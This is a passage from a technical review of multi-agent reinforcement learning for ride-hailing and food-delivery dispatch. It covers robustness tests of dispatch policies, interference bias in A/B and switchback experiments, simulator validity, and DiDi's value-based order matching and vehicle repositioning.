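The citywide result looks better than it is because the random factor averages 1, so fast days offset slow ones. If the policy made the same matches as before, the average wait would hardly change, although passengers would wait 20% longer on the slowest days. The 1.5% increase in the average is therefore weak evidence of how the policy would perform in a snowstorm. A fairer test would keep the factor at 1.2 and report that result separately.

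The incident test is harder. The policy's inputs include the time, waiting passengers, idle drivers and arrival rates, but not travel times, so an accident affects its decisions only by changing the queues. The simulator keeps each trip on its original route, so drivers can't go around the blockage. RAST-MoE's lead over the Transformer grew from 22 seconds to 60, which supports the claim that it handles local shocks better. But a blocked road makes some extra delay unavoidable, and the comparison included no policy retrained for the incidents, so it is unclear how much of the 43 seconds a better policy could have saved.

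The simulator also doesn't model how dispatch affects traffic. Travel times come from a table with one value for each route and hour, so sending hundreds of extra cars downtown doesn't slow anyone down. The test therefore covers traffic that changes for outside reasons, but not congestion that the policy causes.

### A crowd in a quiet part of Shenzhen

The frozen policies differed sharply in the most severe of these tests. In *Scalable Ride-Sourcing Vehicle Rebalancing with Service Accessibility Guarantee*, Jusup, Pásztor and colleagues (2025) repositioned 18,000 simulated vehicles in central Shenzhen between 4 p.m. and 10 p.m. In their mean-field model, vehicles respond only to the fleet's overall distribution, so one policy can control a fleet of any size.

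The researchers also required free vehicles to stay spread out. They measured the spread by entropy, which is highest when vehicles are distributed evenly, and set the minimum allowed entropy to a share $p$ of the maximum. At $p=0$ the policy could maximize profit without this constraint, while at $p=0.85$ it had to keep some vehicles in areas where few people normally request a ride.

All policies trained on historical demand. In the mildest test, the researchers added a little random noise to the demand rates. In another, they shuffled the rates over the evening, so a peak could come at a different time than in training. The policies with $p$ at 0.5 or 0.85 kept nearly as many zones accessible as before, or slightly more. However, accessibility in the shuffled evening also rose when no vehicles were repositioned, so that evening may have been easier.

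Accessibility is a low standard, because a zone counts as accessible if it contains at least one free vehicle, whether one passenger is waiting or a hundred. Jusup and colleagues report only this measure for their tests with noisy and shuffled demand, so those tests do not show how many passengers got a ride.

For the demand shock, they did report how many requests were served. They added a burst of requests between eight and nine in the evening to four zones in a usually quiet part of the city, as if a concert had ended there. With 1,300 requests, the policies that had to keep vehicles spread out served 70–85% of them, while policies with no repositioning, or with repositioning by conventional linear programs, served 30–40%. With 5,200 requests, even the best policies served fewer than half. The paper's conclusion gives the 70–85% figure for "extreme demand shocks", but it applies only to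 the smaller burst.

The policy that maximized profit did worst, even worse than leaving the vehicles alone. It had fitted the fleet closely to historical demand, so it kept hardly any vehicles in the quiet corner. The policy with $p=0.85$, which spread its vehicles most evenly, did best. Spreading vehicles out protects against unexpected demand, with little loss at moderate levels. In the best case, raising $p$ from 0 to 0.5 lowered the share of vehicles with a passenger by less than five percent.

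The policies were not trained on surges in demand such as those caused by concerts. The requirement to spread cars out was meant to give quiet neighbourhoods fair service, but it also happened to protect against a surge in one of them. A surge in an already busy area would be a different test, because the profit-maximizing policy keeps most of its cars there. To protect against surges deliberately, designers could choose the policy with the best worst-case result across a stated set of scenarios.

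Jusup and colleagues also tested the policies with a spread requirement from unfamiliar starting positions. In training, the vehicles had started out distributed like demand, but in the test some or all of them started evenly spread. One policy, which had trained with a fixed approximation of how drivers and passengers are matched, lost almost 20% on a measure of how many zones had nearly all their requests served. The performance of the policy with $p=0.85$, which had learned the matching process from simulated outcomes, hardly changed. All the policies returned to their usual performance as the evening went on. This kind of recovery is why the simulation lemma's bound is so pessimistic.

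### Rivals that react and couriers who refuse

Rival platforms respond to a dispatch policy, unlike weather or concerts. Suppose two platforms charge 20 yuan a ride and share 100 requests equally, so each takes in 1,000 yuan. If one cuts its price to 18 yuan and attracts 70 of the passengers, the other takes in only 600 yuan at its old price. Matching the cut would restore its half of the requests and bring in 900 yuan. A policy that takes demand as given may instead move cars out of the area, which leaves more passengers to the rival.

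The numbers are invented, but they show why recorded demand is a poor guide to competition. The rival set its price partly in response to the platform's policy and would respond differently to a new policy. Experiments with fixed rivals, such as the pi-DDPG test, omit this response.

Drivers who use several apps cause a related problem, because a platform can't see what they are doing for its rivals. Yao (2026), in *Partially Observable Learning for Multi-Platform Dispatch Optimization*, studies this in a simulation of food delivery that uses orders from the Chinese platform Meituan. Every courier in the simulation can work for every platform and may refuse an order. Each platform sees where couriers are and where they have been, but only the part of their planned route that serves its own orders, so a courier who seems free may already be carrying meals for a competitor.

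Refusals can change the best assignment. Suppose the nearest courier is 4 minutes from the restaurant and another is 6 minutes away. If couriers must accept, the platform should choose the nearer one. But suppose the nearer courier is often busy with a rival's orders and refuses half the time, and each refusal adds a 3-minute delay before the platform offers the order to the other courier, who always accepts. Trying the nearer courier first then takes 0.5 × 4 + 0.5 × (3 + 6) = 6.5 minutes on average, so the platform should choose the farther one, who takes 6.

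In Yao's simulator, the chance of a refusal depends on how many orders the courier is carrying, the distance to the pickup and how soon the most urgent order is due. The method, POLO, divides the city into cells and treats each cell of each platform as an agent. For each new order, the agent scores ten nearby couriers together, so one courier's score can depend on which others are available. The agent's reward includes a difference reward based on the value of the orders the courier will deliver on time.

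Yao reports that, compared with the baselines, POLO earned platforms more revenue and reduced courier travel across different numbers of platforms and market sizes. The largest market had 1,418 orders in half an hour. The result supports training with the limited information a real platform has, rather than assuming complete information.

POLO's results don't show how it would do against an unfamiliar rival. Training updates a single policy with experience from all the platforms, and the simulator assigns orders to platforms at random from the same data. The rivals in training are therefore copies of the learner with similar demand. A real competitor might pay couriers more or use a different algorithm. Because the copies learn together, they may also have adapted to one another in ways that wouldn't help against other rivals.

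### Slow drivers and growing queues

A driver can also accept a request and then take too long to complete it. Francos, Garces and Gil (2025), in *Provably Stable Multi-Agent Routing with Bounded-Delay Adversaries in the Decision Loop*, call such drivers adversarial, although they may only be taking a break, or taking a longer route to raise the fare. The paper's dispatch rules are fixed rather than learned, but any policy trained on the assumption that drivers follow instructions would face the same shortage of working time.

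A rule is stable if the number of unserved requests stays within some limit over time. To find the fleet size that guarantees this, let $\lambda$ be the average number of requests per minute, $D$ the minutes a cooperative taxi needs for one request, $\Delta$ the longest delay a driver can add on the way to the passenger and again during the trip, and $F$ the largest share of adversarial drivers. A fleet of $N$ taxis is large enough if

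$$N\ge\lambda D+2\Delta\lambda F$$

The first term is the average number of taxis busy with normal work, and the second is the number added to cover wasted time. In a section of San Francisco, about 1.02 requests arrived per minute. With taxis assigned at random, each request took about 33.9 minutes, slightly more than half of it spent reaching the passenger. An average of 34.6 taxis were therefore busy at once, and 35 were enough if every driver cooperated. With delays of up to 15 minutes before the pickup and 15 after it, the formula gives a required fleet of 47 taxis if 40% of drivers are adversarial, 53 if 60% are, and 59 if 80% are.

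Francos and colleagues simulated 12 hours of requests 100 times for each setting. With 35 taxis, 60% or 80% of them driven by slow, adversarial drivers, the backlog of unserved requests kept growing, even when the platform matched taxis to passengers to keep travel times short. With the larger fleets, the backlog stayed within limits. The platform didn't have to identify the adversarial drivers, but it had to know in advance the largest share of the fleet they could make up.

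The paper also proves that random assignment must fail when the share of adversarial drivers exceeds a threshold. It puts this threshold at one half for 35 taxis, although the averages it reports imply about 57%. Random assignment can still be unstable below the threshold, because the proof uses a very optimistic estimate of how far taxis travel to reach passengers. In the simulation, random assignment failed at 40%.

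A rough calculation suggests that the real limit for random assignment is far lower still. If two of the 35 drivers add the full 30 minutes to every request, the fleet can serve about 1.005 requests per minute, slightly fewer than the 1.02 that arrive. The backlog then grows by only about one request an hour, which could easily go unnoticed in a 12-hour test. A very small change in drivers' behaviour can therefore cause a fleet with no spare capacity to fail, although a fleet with spare cars may absorb a large change.

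### Partners from another training run

Policies can also fail with partners they didn't train with, even when those partners are neither slow nor hostile. In the two-driver example, the best outcome is for one driver to go to cell 1 and the other to stay, but it doesn't matter which driver goes. Driver 1 might learn to go and driver 2 to stay in one training run, and the reverse in another. Each pair earns 31.8 yuan. If driver 1 from the first run is paired with driver 2 from the second, both go and the pair earns 26.8 yuan. If driver 2 from the first run is paired with driver 1 from the second, both stay and the pair earns 28 yuan.

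Marc Lanctot and colleagues turned this kind of swap into a measure called joint-policy correlation in their 2017 paper *A Unified Game-Theoretic Approach to Multiagent Reinforcement Learning*. They trained pairs of agents several times with the same algorithm, changing only the random starting point, and then let every player 1 play with every player 2. If $\bar D$ is the average reward of partners that trained together and $\bar O$ that of partners from different runs, the proportional loss is

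$$\frac{\bar D-\bar O}{\bar D}$$

For the two drivers, the loss is (31.8 − 27.4)/31.8, or about 14%. In a laser-tag game in which each player sees only part of a small maze, independent learners lost 34% on one map and 72% on another. In a game of gathering apples, they lost less than 1%. Training policies together therefore doesn't always make them depend on their partners. The danger is greater when a good move depends on an arbitrary convention, such as which of two drivers goes.

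The swapped partners in this test are still quite similar, since they come from the same algorithm, rewards and game. Later work has found much larger losses even with partners this similar. In 2020, Hengyuan Hu and colleagues tested agents on Hanabi, a cooperative card game in which players give hints about each other's cards. Agents that scored about 24 out of 25 with their training partners scored less than 3 with partners from other runs, because each pair had developed its own code. Training that discouraged arbitrary codes, together with an extra prediction task, raised the score with new partners to about 22 and barely lowered the score with familiar ones.

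Melting Pot, a set of tests that Google DeepMind published in 2021, places trained agents among unfamiliar ones in more than 80 situations, some cooperative and some competitive. The tests revealed weaknesses that training results had not shown. The unfamiliar agents can behave quite differently from those in training, so they resemble a real rival more closely than agents from another run of the same algorithm do.

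If a central matcher prevents two cars from taking the same request, the cars don't need a convention for who goes. Separate platforms have no common matcher, so their policies could come to rely on each other's behavior. A market like Yao's would be a good place to test this, by training the policy in several separate runs and then having platforms from different runs compete for the same couriers.

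## Why ordinary tests miss these failures

Companies usually test a new policy with a randomized trial, often called an A/B test. The platform gives the new policy to a random group of drivers, keeps the others on the old one, and compares their average earnings:

$$\hat\tau_{\text{trial}}=\bar Y_{\text{new group}}-\bar Y_{\text{old group}}$$

What the platform needs to know is how average earnings would change if every driver switched:

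$$\tau=\bar Y(\text{all on new})-\bar Y(\text{all on old})$$

An A/B test gives some drivers a new policy and compares their earnings with those of drivers on the old one. The difference matches the effect of giving every driver the new policy only if one driver's policy doesn't affect what the others earn. In ride-hailing, both groups compete for the same riders, so the policy given to one group changes the other's results, which statisticians call interference.

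### A gain in the trial and a loss in the rollout

In the ten-driver example, area A has six requests worth 10 each and area B has four worth 8 each. The old policy sends half the drivers to each area, and they earn 8.2 on average. The new policy sends every driver to A. The platform tries it on one driver who would otherwise have gone to B, and she earns 10. The other nine drivers, five in A and four in B, average about 9.1, so the trial shows a gain of about 10%. If the platform then gives the new policy to all ten drivers, they earn 6 each on average, 27% less than before the trial.

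The trial was right about the one driver. Area B had five drivers for four requests, so moving her to A even raised the total. But a larger trial would also have been misleading, as the table shows for trials that draw half of their drivers from each area:

| Drivers on new policy | Their average | Average of the others | Apparent effect | Average of all ten |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 8.20 | – | 8.20 |
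| 2 | 10.00 | 9.00 | +1.00 | 9.20 |
| 4 | 8.57 | 8.29 | +0.29 | 8.40 |
| 6 | 7.50 | 7.75 | −0.25 | 7.60 |
| 8 | 6.67 | 7.33 | −0.67 | 6.80 |
| 10 | 6.00 | – | – | 6.00 |

With about half the drivers in each group, the trial shows almost no effect, although a full rollout would cost each driver 2.2. Crowding in A also hurts the drivers on the old policy who go there, so the harm largely cancels out when the two groups are compared.

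### How large the bias is in real marketplaces

Holtz, Lobel and colleagues (2020), in *Reducing Interference Bias in Online Marketplace Pricing Experiments*, measured interference on Airbnb by running two kinds of trial at once. They grouped listings into clusters that the same people tended to view in one search. In a quarter of the clusters, they assigned higher or lower guest fees to each listing separately. In the rest, they assigned higher or lower fees to whole clusters, so guests mostly compared listings with the same treatment.

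In the listing-level trial, the higher fees appeared to reduce bookings, but an estimated 32.6% of that reduction came from interference. A guest who avoids a listing with a higher fee may book a similar one with a lower fee, which widens the gap between the groups without changing total bookings. The published version, *Reducing Interference Bias in Online Marketplace Experiments Using Cluster Randomization* (2025), lowers the figure to about 20%. Both figures are minimums, because some guests also compare listings from different clusters. A second trial, of Airbnb's price suggestions to hosts, gave an estimate of 54%, but too imprecisely to rule out zero.

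*Trustworthy Online Marketplace Experimentation with Budget-split Design* (2020) found that experiments in an advertising marketplace typically overestimated effects by one to two times when they ignored interference. The bias had not yet reversed the sign of any effect, although the paper says it could. The ten-driver example is therefore more extreme than these measured cases, but none of them tested a dispatch policy.

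Theory also predicts that trials exaggerate gains when supply is limited. Suppose 100 drivers can serve 100 requests an hour, and half of the passengers get a coupon that raises their requests from 50 to 55. Total requests rise to 105, but drivers can still serve only 100, so the coupon group gets about 52.4 trips and the other group 47.6. The trial shows a 10% gain, even though giving everyone the coupon would add no trips.

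*Reducing Marketplace Interference Bias Via Shadow Prices* (Bright, Delarue and Lobel, 2022) proves that in large markets the standard estimate overstates the effect of such a change if the change moves demand in the same direction for every type of passenger. In simulations with New York taxi data, total value rose by up to 20% less than demand when drivers were scarce, and the standard estimate did not capture the difference.

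### Correcting an ordinary trial

Bright and colleagues correct the estimate by valuing each extra request at its shadow price, which is how much one more request would raise the value of the best possible matching. In the coupon example, every driver is already busy, so the shadow price and the corrected estimate are both zero. But the method requires the matching rule to stay the same for everyone, so it works for testing coupons but not a new dispatch policy.

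*Markovian Interference in Experiments* (Farias, Li and colleagues, 2022) covers experiments in which the new policy can change what happens next. In a taxi version of the paper's example, a car earns 1 per step in a busy area and nothing in a quiet one. Under the old policy, it is equally likely to be in either area at the next step. The new policy only raises the probability that a car in the busy area stays there, from 50% to 60%. Using the new policy all the time raises average earnings per step from 0.5 to about 0.556.

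Suppose the trial picks one of the two policies at random at every step. Earnings in each step depend only on where the car already is, so both policies have the same average and the trial reports no effect. The researchers replace each reward with an action value, which includes later earnings:

$$\hat\tau_{DQ}=\frac{1}{|T_1|}\sum_{t\in T_1}\hat Q(s_t,a_t)-\frac{1}{|T_0|}\sum_{t\in T_0}\hat Q(s_t,a_t)$$

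Here $T_1$ and $T_0$ are the steps under the new and the old policy, and $\hat Q$ is the estimated action value if the trial keeps mixing the two policies at random. With accurate action values, the estimate is 0.0554, close to the true effect of 0.0556. The remaining bias shrinks with the square of the policy's effect on transitions, so the method works best for small changes. It also had much lower error than the standard estimate in a city-scale ride-hailing simulator.

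Both corrections measure a slope at the trial's own mix of policies and extend it to a full rollout. In the ten-driver table, the total falls by 4 per driver between the fourth switch and the sixth. Extending that slope to all ten drivers predicts a loss of 4 per driver, but the actual loss is 2.2. The prediction gets the direction right, unlike the ordinary trial, but overstates the loss because the first drivers to switch raised the total.

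### Assigning whole areas or cities

Another option is to assign the policy to groups of drivers who rarely compete with drivers outside their group. With $C_1$ and $C_0$ as the sets of areas on the new and the old policy, and $\bar Y_c$ as the average result in area $c$, the estimate is

$$\hat\tau_{\text{cluster}}=\frac{1}{|C_1|}\sum_{c\in C_1}\bar Y_c-\frac{1}{|C_0|}\sum_{c\in C_0}\bar Y_c$$

Neighbourhoods make poor clusters because drivers cross their borders all day. Whole cities are better separated, but there are few of them and they differ in many ways. Analysts can partly correct for this by comparing changes over time:

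$$\hat\tau_{\text{city}}=(Y^{\text{new}}_{\text{after}}-Y^{\text{new}}_{\text{before}})-(Y^{\text{old}}_{\text{after}}-Y^{\text{old}}_{\text{before}})$$

If trips rise by 5% in the city with the new policy and by 3% in similar cities without it, the estimated effect is two percentage points. But if only one city has the policy, a rival's withdrawal from that city in the same month would look like an effect of the policy.

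Bias and precision often conflict in this way. *Interference, Bias, and Variance in Two-Sided Marketplace Experimentation* (2021) finds that interference bias can be as large as the effect of a full rollout, but designs with less bias can have more variance. Bias also depends on the balance of the market. A driver-level trial has little bias when requests are plentiful. In the ten-driver example, up to six drivers can go to A without taking requests from each other. Johari, Li and Liskovich (2020), in *Experimental Design in Two-Sided Platforms*, propose randomizing customers and suppliers at the same time. In their model, suitable versions of this design have no bias when either side is very scarce, and relatively little when the market is more balanced.

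### Switching a whole market back and forth

A switchback experiment avoids competition between the two groups by putting everyone in a market on the same policy at any one time. Kastelman and Ramesh (2018) report in *To A/B or not to A/B, that is the question* that the dispatch team at the food delivery company DoorDash uses switchbacks because simple A/B tests were often ineffective. The simplest estimate of the new policy's effect is the average result in its time blocks minus the average in the old policy's.

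When a test alternates between two policies, each one starts with the cars where the other left them, an effect called carry-over. Suppose a region completes 100 trips an hour once the new policy has settled in and 90 under the old one, but 95 in the first hour after any switch. If the platform switches every hour, both policies average 95 and look identical. With two-hour blocks, the averages are 97.5 and 92.5, so the measured difference is 5, half the true one. With four-hour blocks, it is 7.5. Discarding the first hour after each switch in these longer blocks recovers the full difference of 10 but leaves less data.

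Carry-over can also exaggerate a gain. A policy that favours long, well-paid trips to the suburbs is credited with the fares in its own block but leaves the next block short of cars.

Bojinov, Simchi-Levi and Zhao (2020), in *Design and Analysis of Switchback Experiments*, use an estimator that counts only hours free of carry-over. If carry-over lasts $m$ hours and the experiment lasts $T$, the estimate is

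$$\hat\tau_{\text{switch}}=\frac{1}{T-m}\sum_{t=m+1}^{T}Y_t\left[\frac{N_t}{\Pr(N_t=1)}-\frac{O_t}{\Pr(O_t=1)}\right]$$

$Y_t$ is the result in hour $t$. $N_t$ is 1 if the new policy ran in hour $t$ and the previous $m$ hours, and 0 otherwise. $O_t$ is defined the same way for the old policy. Dividing by the probabilities gives more weight to hours that were less likely to be usable.

Suppose a four-hour experiment has two blocks, a coin flip decides which policy each block gets, and effects carry over for one hour. With 100 trips under the new policy and 90 under the old, as before, the estimate is 267 if both blocks get the new policy, −240 if both get the old one, and 6.7 if they get one each, in either order. These four equally likely results average 10, the true difference, so the estimator is unbiased. But single results vary too much for a two-block test to be useful, so a real experiment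 needs many more blocks.

Shorter blocks allow more coin flips but leave fewer usable hours. Bojinov and colleagues looked for the design with the smallest worst-case variance. If effects carry over for $m$ hours, and the experiment's length is a multiple of $m$ and at least $4m$, the best design flips a coin every $m$ hours, except that the first and last blocks last $2m$ hours. They cite evidence that the effects of surge pricing in ride-hailing fade after one or two hours, depending on the size of the city. With two hours of carry-over, the platform should therefore flip a coin every two hours.

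When blocks are as long as the carry-over, an hour is usable only if the previous block had the same policy. Choosing each block's policy by coin flip makes this happen about half the time, while strict alternation leaves no usable hours.

Platforms often use simpler test designs. In *Reinforcement Learning in the Wild*, Sadeghi Eshkevari, Tang and colleagues (2022) alternated two dispatch policies every three hours for two weeks in five DiDi cities. If one policy's effects lasted two hours after a switch, only the last hour of each block would be free of them. A day contains eight such blocks, so each policy would run during the same hours every day unless the order changed.

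One of the cities supplied almost 4.5 million samples, but two weeks contain only 112 three-hour blocks. *Randomization Tests in Switchback Experiments* (2026) warns that the number of observations can therefore give a false impression of a test's power, which also depends on block length and how many initial periods the analysts discard. Running the test in several regions can help, and *Robust and efficient multiple-unit switchback experimentation* (2025) proposes balanced designs for this that increase power while allowing for carry-over.

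Switchback tests with blocks of a day or less miss slow effects. If a policy gradually changes where drivers choose to work, or leads a rival to cut its prices a month later, the change affects both policies in the test, so comparing them doesn't reveal it. A long comparison between cities is more likely to detect such changes.

### What a simulator can establish

A simulator can run the same day twice, once with every driver on the old policy and once with everyone on the new one. The estimate is the average difference over $K$ pairs of runs, each with the same random seed $k$ for both policies:

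$$\hat\tau_{\text{sim}}=\frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\left[Y_k(\text{all on new})-Y_k(\text{all on old})\right]$$

Testing in a simulator removes interference between groups and lets any share of drivers use the policy, but the results are only as accurate as the simulator's rules.

Lin and colleagues checked their DiDi simulator by comparing the value of served orders with real records in ten-minute intervals. The simulated values accounted for about 93% of the variation in the real ones (r-squared = 0.93). A good match was partly guaranteed, because much of that variation follows the daily rhythm of demand and the simulator drew its orders from real orders at the same time of day.

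The comparison also used a simulator without any repositioning policy. The researchers then used that simulator to train and test policies that managed more than 5,000 available cars at a time. Testing used different random seeds from training, so the policies faced new orders and driver schedules, but under the same rules. Neither the comparison nor this testing shows how real riders and drivers would respond to thousands of cars moving differently.

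Two simulators can both reproduce past data exactly, yet one can predict a gain from a new policy and the other a loss. In the ten-driver example, the old policy sends five drivers to A, and each completes a trip. If the platform records only completed trips, a simulator with six requests in A and another with ten both reproduce the recorded total of 82. When all ten drivers go to A, the first predicts a total of 60 and the second predicts 100. The second therefore shows a 22% gain for a policy that loses 27% when A has only six requests.

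A better check is to predict the effect of a policy change and then measure it in a live experiment. Sadeghi Eshkevari and colleagues' results allow a rough comparison in two cities, where the simulator predicted income gains of 4.3% and 1.4% and live tests found gains of 2.0% and 1.3%. They consider the simulator fairly realistic because the predicted and measured changes were in the same direction. The live policy was more limited than the simulated one, so the gap in the first city isn't necessarily due to the simulator, but two cities are too few to show that its predictions are reliable.

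### What RideGym standardizes

Most research groups build their own simulators, which also makes their results hard to compare. RideGym, by Zhao and colleagues, separates the policy from the rest of the simulation, so researchers can test different policies with the same orders, road network, vehicles, route planner and reward, through the same set of commands.

In the main test, 1,000 shared cars served Manhattan on April 14, 2026, after the learned policies had trained on data from the previous week. The researchers compared five versions of deep Q-learning that score each pairing of a car and an order. They trained each with two kinds of exploration noise. One forces randomly chosen pairings into the assignment. The other adds random numbers to the scores, in proportion to how much the scores vary. These are the shares of requests that received a car in the evening peak:

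| Method | Forced pairings | Scaled noise |
|---|---|---|
| Assignment-Net | 73.7% | 87.2% |
| MF-DDQN | 71.6% | 80.2% |
| CV-Net | 75.1% | 79.4% |
| REDA | 75.0% | 79.0% |
| BMG-Q | 76.2% | 78.7% |

The two weakest learned methods with forced pairings became the two strongest with scaled noise, while the strongest became the weakest. A rule that gives each order to the nearest available car served 78.4% of orders. It beat every learned method trained with forced pairings and lost to every one trained with scaled noise, although the gap with BMG-Q was within the variation between runs. Whether learning appears to help could therefore depend on which kind of noise a paper reports.

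Each result is an average of three runs, which varied by less than one percentage point, far too little to explain the largest changes. But RideGym's standard conditions leave out some of the main causes of failure. The reported tests use one method for the whole fleet, include no rival platform, and cover two hours of a single day.

### What an adequate test would vary

Tests should vary the share of drivers on the new policy from one driver to the whole fleet, and should measure total earnings as well as the difference between groups. In the ten-driver table, total earnings peak when two drivers use the new policy, which neither a small trial nor a comparison of 0% with 100% would show. A live platform could test different shares in different cities.

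A policy trained alongside copies of itself should also be tested with policies from other training runs, drivers who ignore advice, and rivals that change their prices. The tests should include surges in demand in places that are normally quiet, as in the Shenzhen test, and both shortages and surpluses of cars.

The random seed needs to vary in both training and testing. Testing one trained policy on many simulated days shows how much its performance varies with the orders it happens to receive, but not whether another training run would have produced an equally good policy.

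Tests should vary these factors together, because a policy that handles a concert well when a fifth of drivers use it may send far too many cars there when everyone does. Five shares, three sets of partners, four demand patterns and five training seeds make 300 combinations. RideGym simulates an hour of Manhattan in under a minute, so one run of each would take less than five hours if the added partners didn't slow it down. Training the five policies would take longer.

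## Coordinating many vehicles through matching, rewards and shared training

Values learned for one driver can lead to poor decisions when many drivers act on them separately. A platform can instead use those values to decide for all drivers together. Xu, Li and colleagues (2018) proposed this approach for DiDi in *Large-Scale Order Dispatch in On-Demand Ride-Hailing Platforms*. In the company's own account, *Ride-hailing Order Dispatching at DiDi via Reinforcement Learning*, Qin, Tang and colleagues report that it was deployed in more than 20 major Chinese cities.

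### One driver's values, one matching for everyone

DiDi originally broadcast each request to all drivers within a certain radius and gave it to whoever accepted first. It then moved to central matching, which at first only kept pickup distances short and later used the learned values.

The learning step takes in records of all drivers' trips and idle movements over a period such as a month. A state is a hexagonal cell of the map at a certain time of day. Its value $V(s)$ is what a typical driver there will earn by the end of the day. If a driver in state $s$ takes $\tau$ time steps to pick up a passenger and complete the trip, earns $r$ and ends in state $s'$, the estimate changes to

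$$V(s)\leftarrow V(s)+\alpha\left[r+\gamma^{\tau}V(s')-V(s)\right]$$

This update estimates what drivers earned under the existing dispatch policy, so it omits the maximum that Q-learning uses to find a better policy. The estimate is still single-agent, because a driver's state doesn't include the other drivers' locations.

Coordination happens in the matching step, which runs every few seconds. For each possible pairing of an order $o$ and a driver $x$, the platform computes a weight:

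$$w_{ox}=p_o+\gamma^{\tau}V(\text{destination on arrival})-V(\text{driver's position now})$$

Here $p_o$ is the expected fare, discounted for the time it takes to earn it. The rest of the formula is the difference between the value of the place where the trip ends and the value of the place the driver would leave. The platform then solves

$$\max_z\sum_{o,x}w_{ox}z_{ox}\quad\text{with}\quad\sum_x z_{ox}\le1\text{ for each order},\quad\sum_o z_{ox}\le1\text{ for each driver}$$

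where $z_{ox}$ is 1 if driver $x$ gets order $o$ and 0 otherwise. The first constraint prevents two drivers from getting the same order, and the second prevents one driver from getting two.

Suppose order X pays 12 yuan and ends in the centre, while order Y pays 20 and ends in a suburb. Driver 2 is farther from both passengers, so she would reach each destination later, when less of the evening rush is left. Without discounting, the weights are:

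| | Order X | Order Y |
|---|---|---|
| Driver 1 | 12 + 28 − 30 = 10 | 20 + 15 − 30 = 5 |
| Driver 2 | 12 + 26 − 29 = 9 | 20 + 10 − 29 = 1 |

Both drivers would want Y based on fares alone, but with the learned values they both want X. If each chose separately, one would have no passenger and nobody would serve Y. The matching gives X to driver 2 and Y to driver 1, for a total of 14. Giving X to driver 1, who has the highest single weight, would bring the total to only 11.

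Subtracting the value of the driver's current position doesn't change the matching when every driver gets an order. When there are more drivers than orders, it favours drivers in quiet places, who have less to lose by leaving. Qin and colleagues consider this fairer. They also explain that DiDi's earlier system did not simply use fares as weights, because the platform would have kept passing over short trips when orders outnumbered drivers.

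The constraints apply only to the current batch, so drivers can still crowd together later. If twenty matched trips end in the centre at the same time, the formula adds the centre's full value to each, even if only ten drivers can earn that much there. The values come from a whole fleet's records, so they include the usual competition between drivers, but they do not respond to a sudden increase in it. DiDi deals with this slowly, by collecting records under the new policy and estimating the values again after days or weeks.

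*Combinatorial Optimization Meets Reinforcement Learning* makes the related criticism that the gains are limited when learning informs the matching but not vice versa.

Central matching also takes computing time. *Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Order-dispatching via Order-Vehicle Distribution Matching* (Zhou, Jin and colleagues, 2019) points out that it has to consider all possible matches among thousands of vehicles and orders. In practice, DiDi ignores pairs that are too far apart, and fast algorithms exist for matching the rest. The platform learns the values in advance, so matching with them is no harder than matching to minimize pickup distance.

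DiDi later replaced the table of values with a neural network, which can estimate values even for places that few drivers have visited. In live tests in several more cities, the network raised driver income, the share of requests that got a driver and the share of completed trips by 0.5–2% over the existing system. The tests switched between policies every three hours, so the effects of one policy may have carried over into the next period and affected the results. Still, the gains across whole markets show that values learned for one driver can be useful to thousands of drivers.

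### Spreading idle vehicles across a city

Repositioning is harder to coordinate this way because there is no order yet to reserve for one driver. Lin and colleagues' simulator of Chengdu has 504 hexagonal cells and an average of 5,356 idle vehicles per ten-minute step. Each vehicle can stay or move to one of up to six neighbouring cells. The goal is to raise the total value of the orders served in a day.

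The baseline, independent DQN, uses deep Q-learning with one network for all vehicles. The network estimates the value of each move from a vehicle's cell, the time, and the number of vehicles and orders in every cell. Each vehicle then chooses its own move using this information about the whole fleet, so only the decisions are independent.

Lin and colleagues developed three ways to coordinate the vehicles. In one of them, contextual DQN, the network estimates one value per destination cell, so a move to a cell has the same value wherever the vehicle starts. A rule forbids moves to cells with a lower value than the current one. If cell A has a value of 12 and its neighbour B has a value of 15, vehicles can move from A to B but not back, which stops them from wasting fuel by swapping places.

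The rule allows all the vehicles in A to go to B. Contextual actor-critic reduces that risk by having each vehicle choose randomly among the permitted moves, using learned probabilities. A shared critic estimates the value of each cell.

The third method uses those cell values to plan all the moves centrally. Let $y_{ij}$ be the number of vehicles sent from cell $i$ to cell $j$, $c_{ij}$ the cost of the move, and $n_j$ the predicted number of orders in $j$. The planner solves

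$$\max_y\sum_{i,j}(V_j-c_{ij})\,y_{ij}-\lambda\sum_k\Big[\sum_{j\in G_k}\Big(n_j-\sum_i y_{ij}\Big)\Big]^2$$

where $G_k$ is a group of neighbouring cells. The planner must also account for every available vehicle. The first part rewards moves to valuable cells and would send everyone to the best one nearby. The second penalizes a group of cells for having more or fewer vehicles than orders. Lin and colleagues call this a linear program, although the squared penalty makes it quadratic.

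In the ten-driver example, suppose areas A and B are separate groups with values of 10 and 8, and A has six orders while B has four. The method then sends $6+1/(2\lambda)$ drivers to A, up to a maximum of ten. If $\lambda$ is 0.125 or less, all ten go to A. If it is 0.5, seven do, as in the selfish equilibrium. If it is 2, the formula gives 6.25, which rounds to the best split of six and four. The method therefore depends on a well-chosen $\lambda$, a good forecast of orders, and vehicles that follow instructions.

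This table gives the value of served orders as a percentage of the value with no management. The second column gives the result after subtracting a fuel cost of 0.6 yuan per move, and the last column gives the number of moves per simulated day when moves have this cost.

| Policy | Free moves | Moves cost money | Moves |
|---|---|---|---|
| No management | 100.0 | 100.0 | – |
| Random moves | 105.7 | 103.0 | – |
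| Independent DQN | 114.1 | 110.8 | 606,932 |
| Contextual DQN | 115.2 | 112.5 | 562,427 |
| Contextual actor-critic | 115.3 | 112.7 | 408,859 |
| Actor-critic with linear program | – | 113.6 | 304,752 |

Independent DQN beat no management by a wide margin and came within about one point of the coordinated methods when moves were free. That is a strong result for vehicles that choose separately, but random moves alone achieved about 40% of the gain, so no management is an easy baseline to beat. Independent DQN's score of 114.1 is also the average of its best three runs out of six, because results varied a lot between runs, while the other methods' scores are averages of all three of their runs.

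Coordination mattered more when moves cost money. The linear program beat independent DQN by 2.8 points with half as many moves. It avoided detours, whereas the actor-critic often sent some vehicles directly from cell A to cell B and others through a third cell. The gap was larger in Wuhan, where the linear program scored 114.9 and independent DQN scored 108.5.

Lin and colleagues also tested which parts of their methods produced the gains. When moves were free, removing the ban on moves to less valuable cells lowered the actor-critic's result only from 115.3 to 114.8, within the variation between runs, but increased the number of moves by about half. Changing the reward had a much larger effect. When each vehicle was rewarded with its cell's total revenue instead of the average per vehicle, the actor-critic dropped to 105.8, about the same as random moves, and contextual DQN dropped to 108.0.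 Averaging can still send two drivers after one large order, but in this simulation it prevented much worse crowding.

### A critic that takes in everyone's actions

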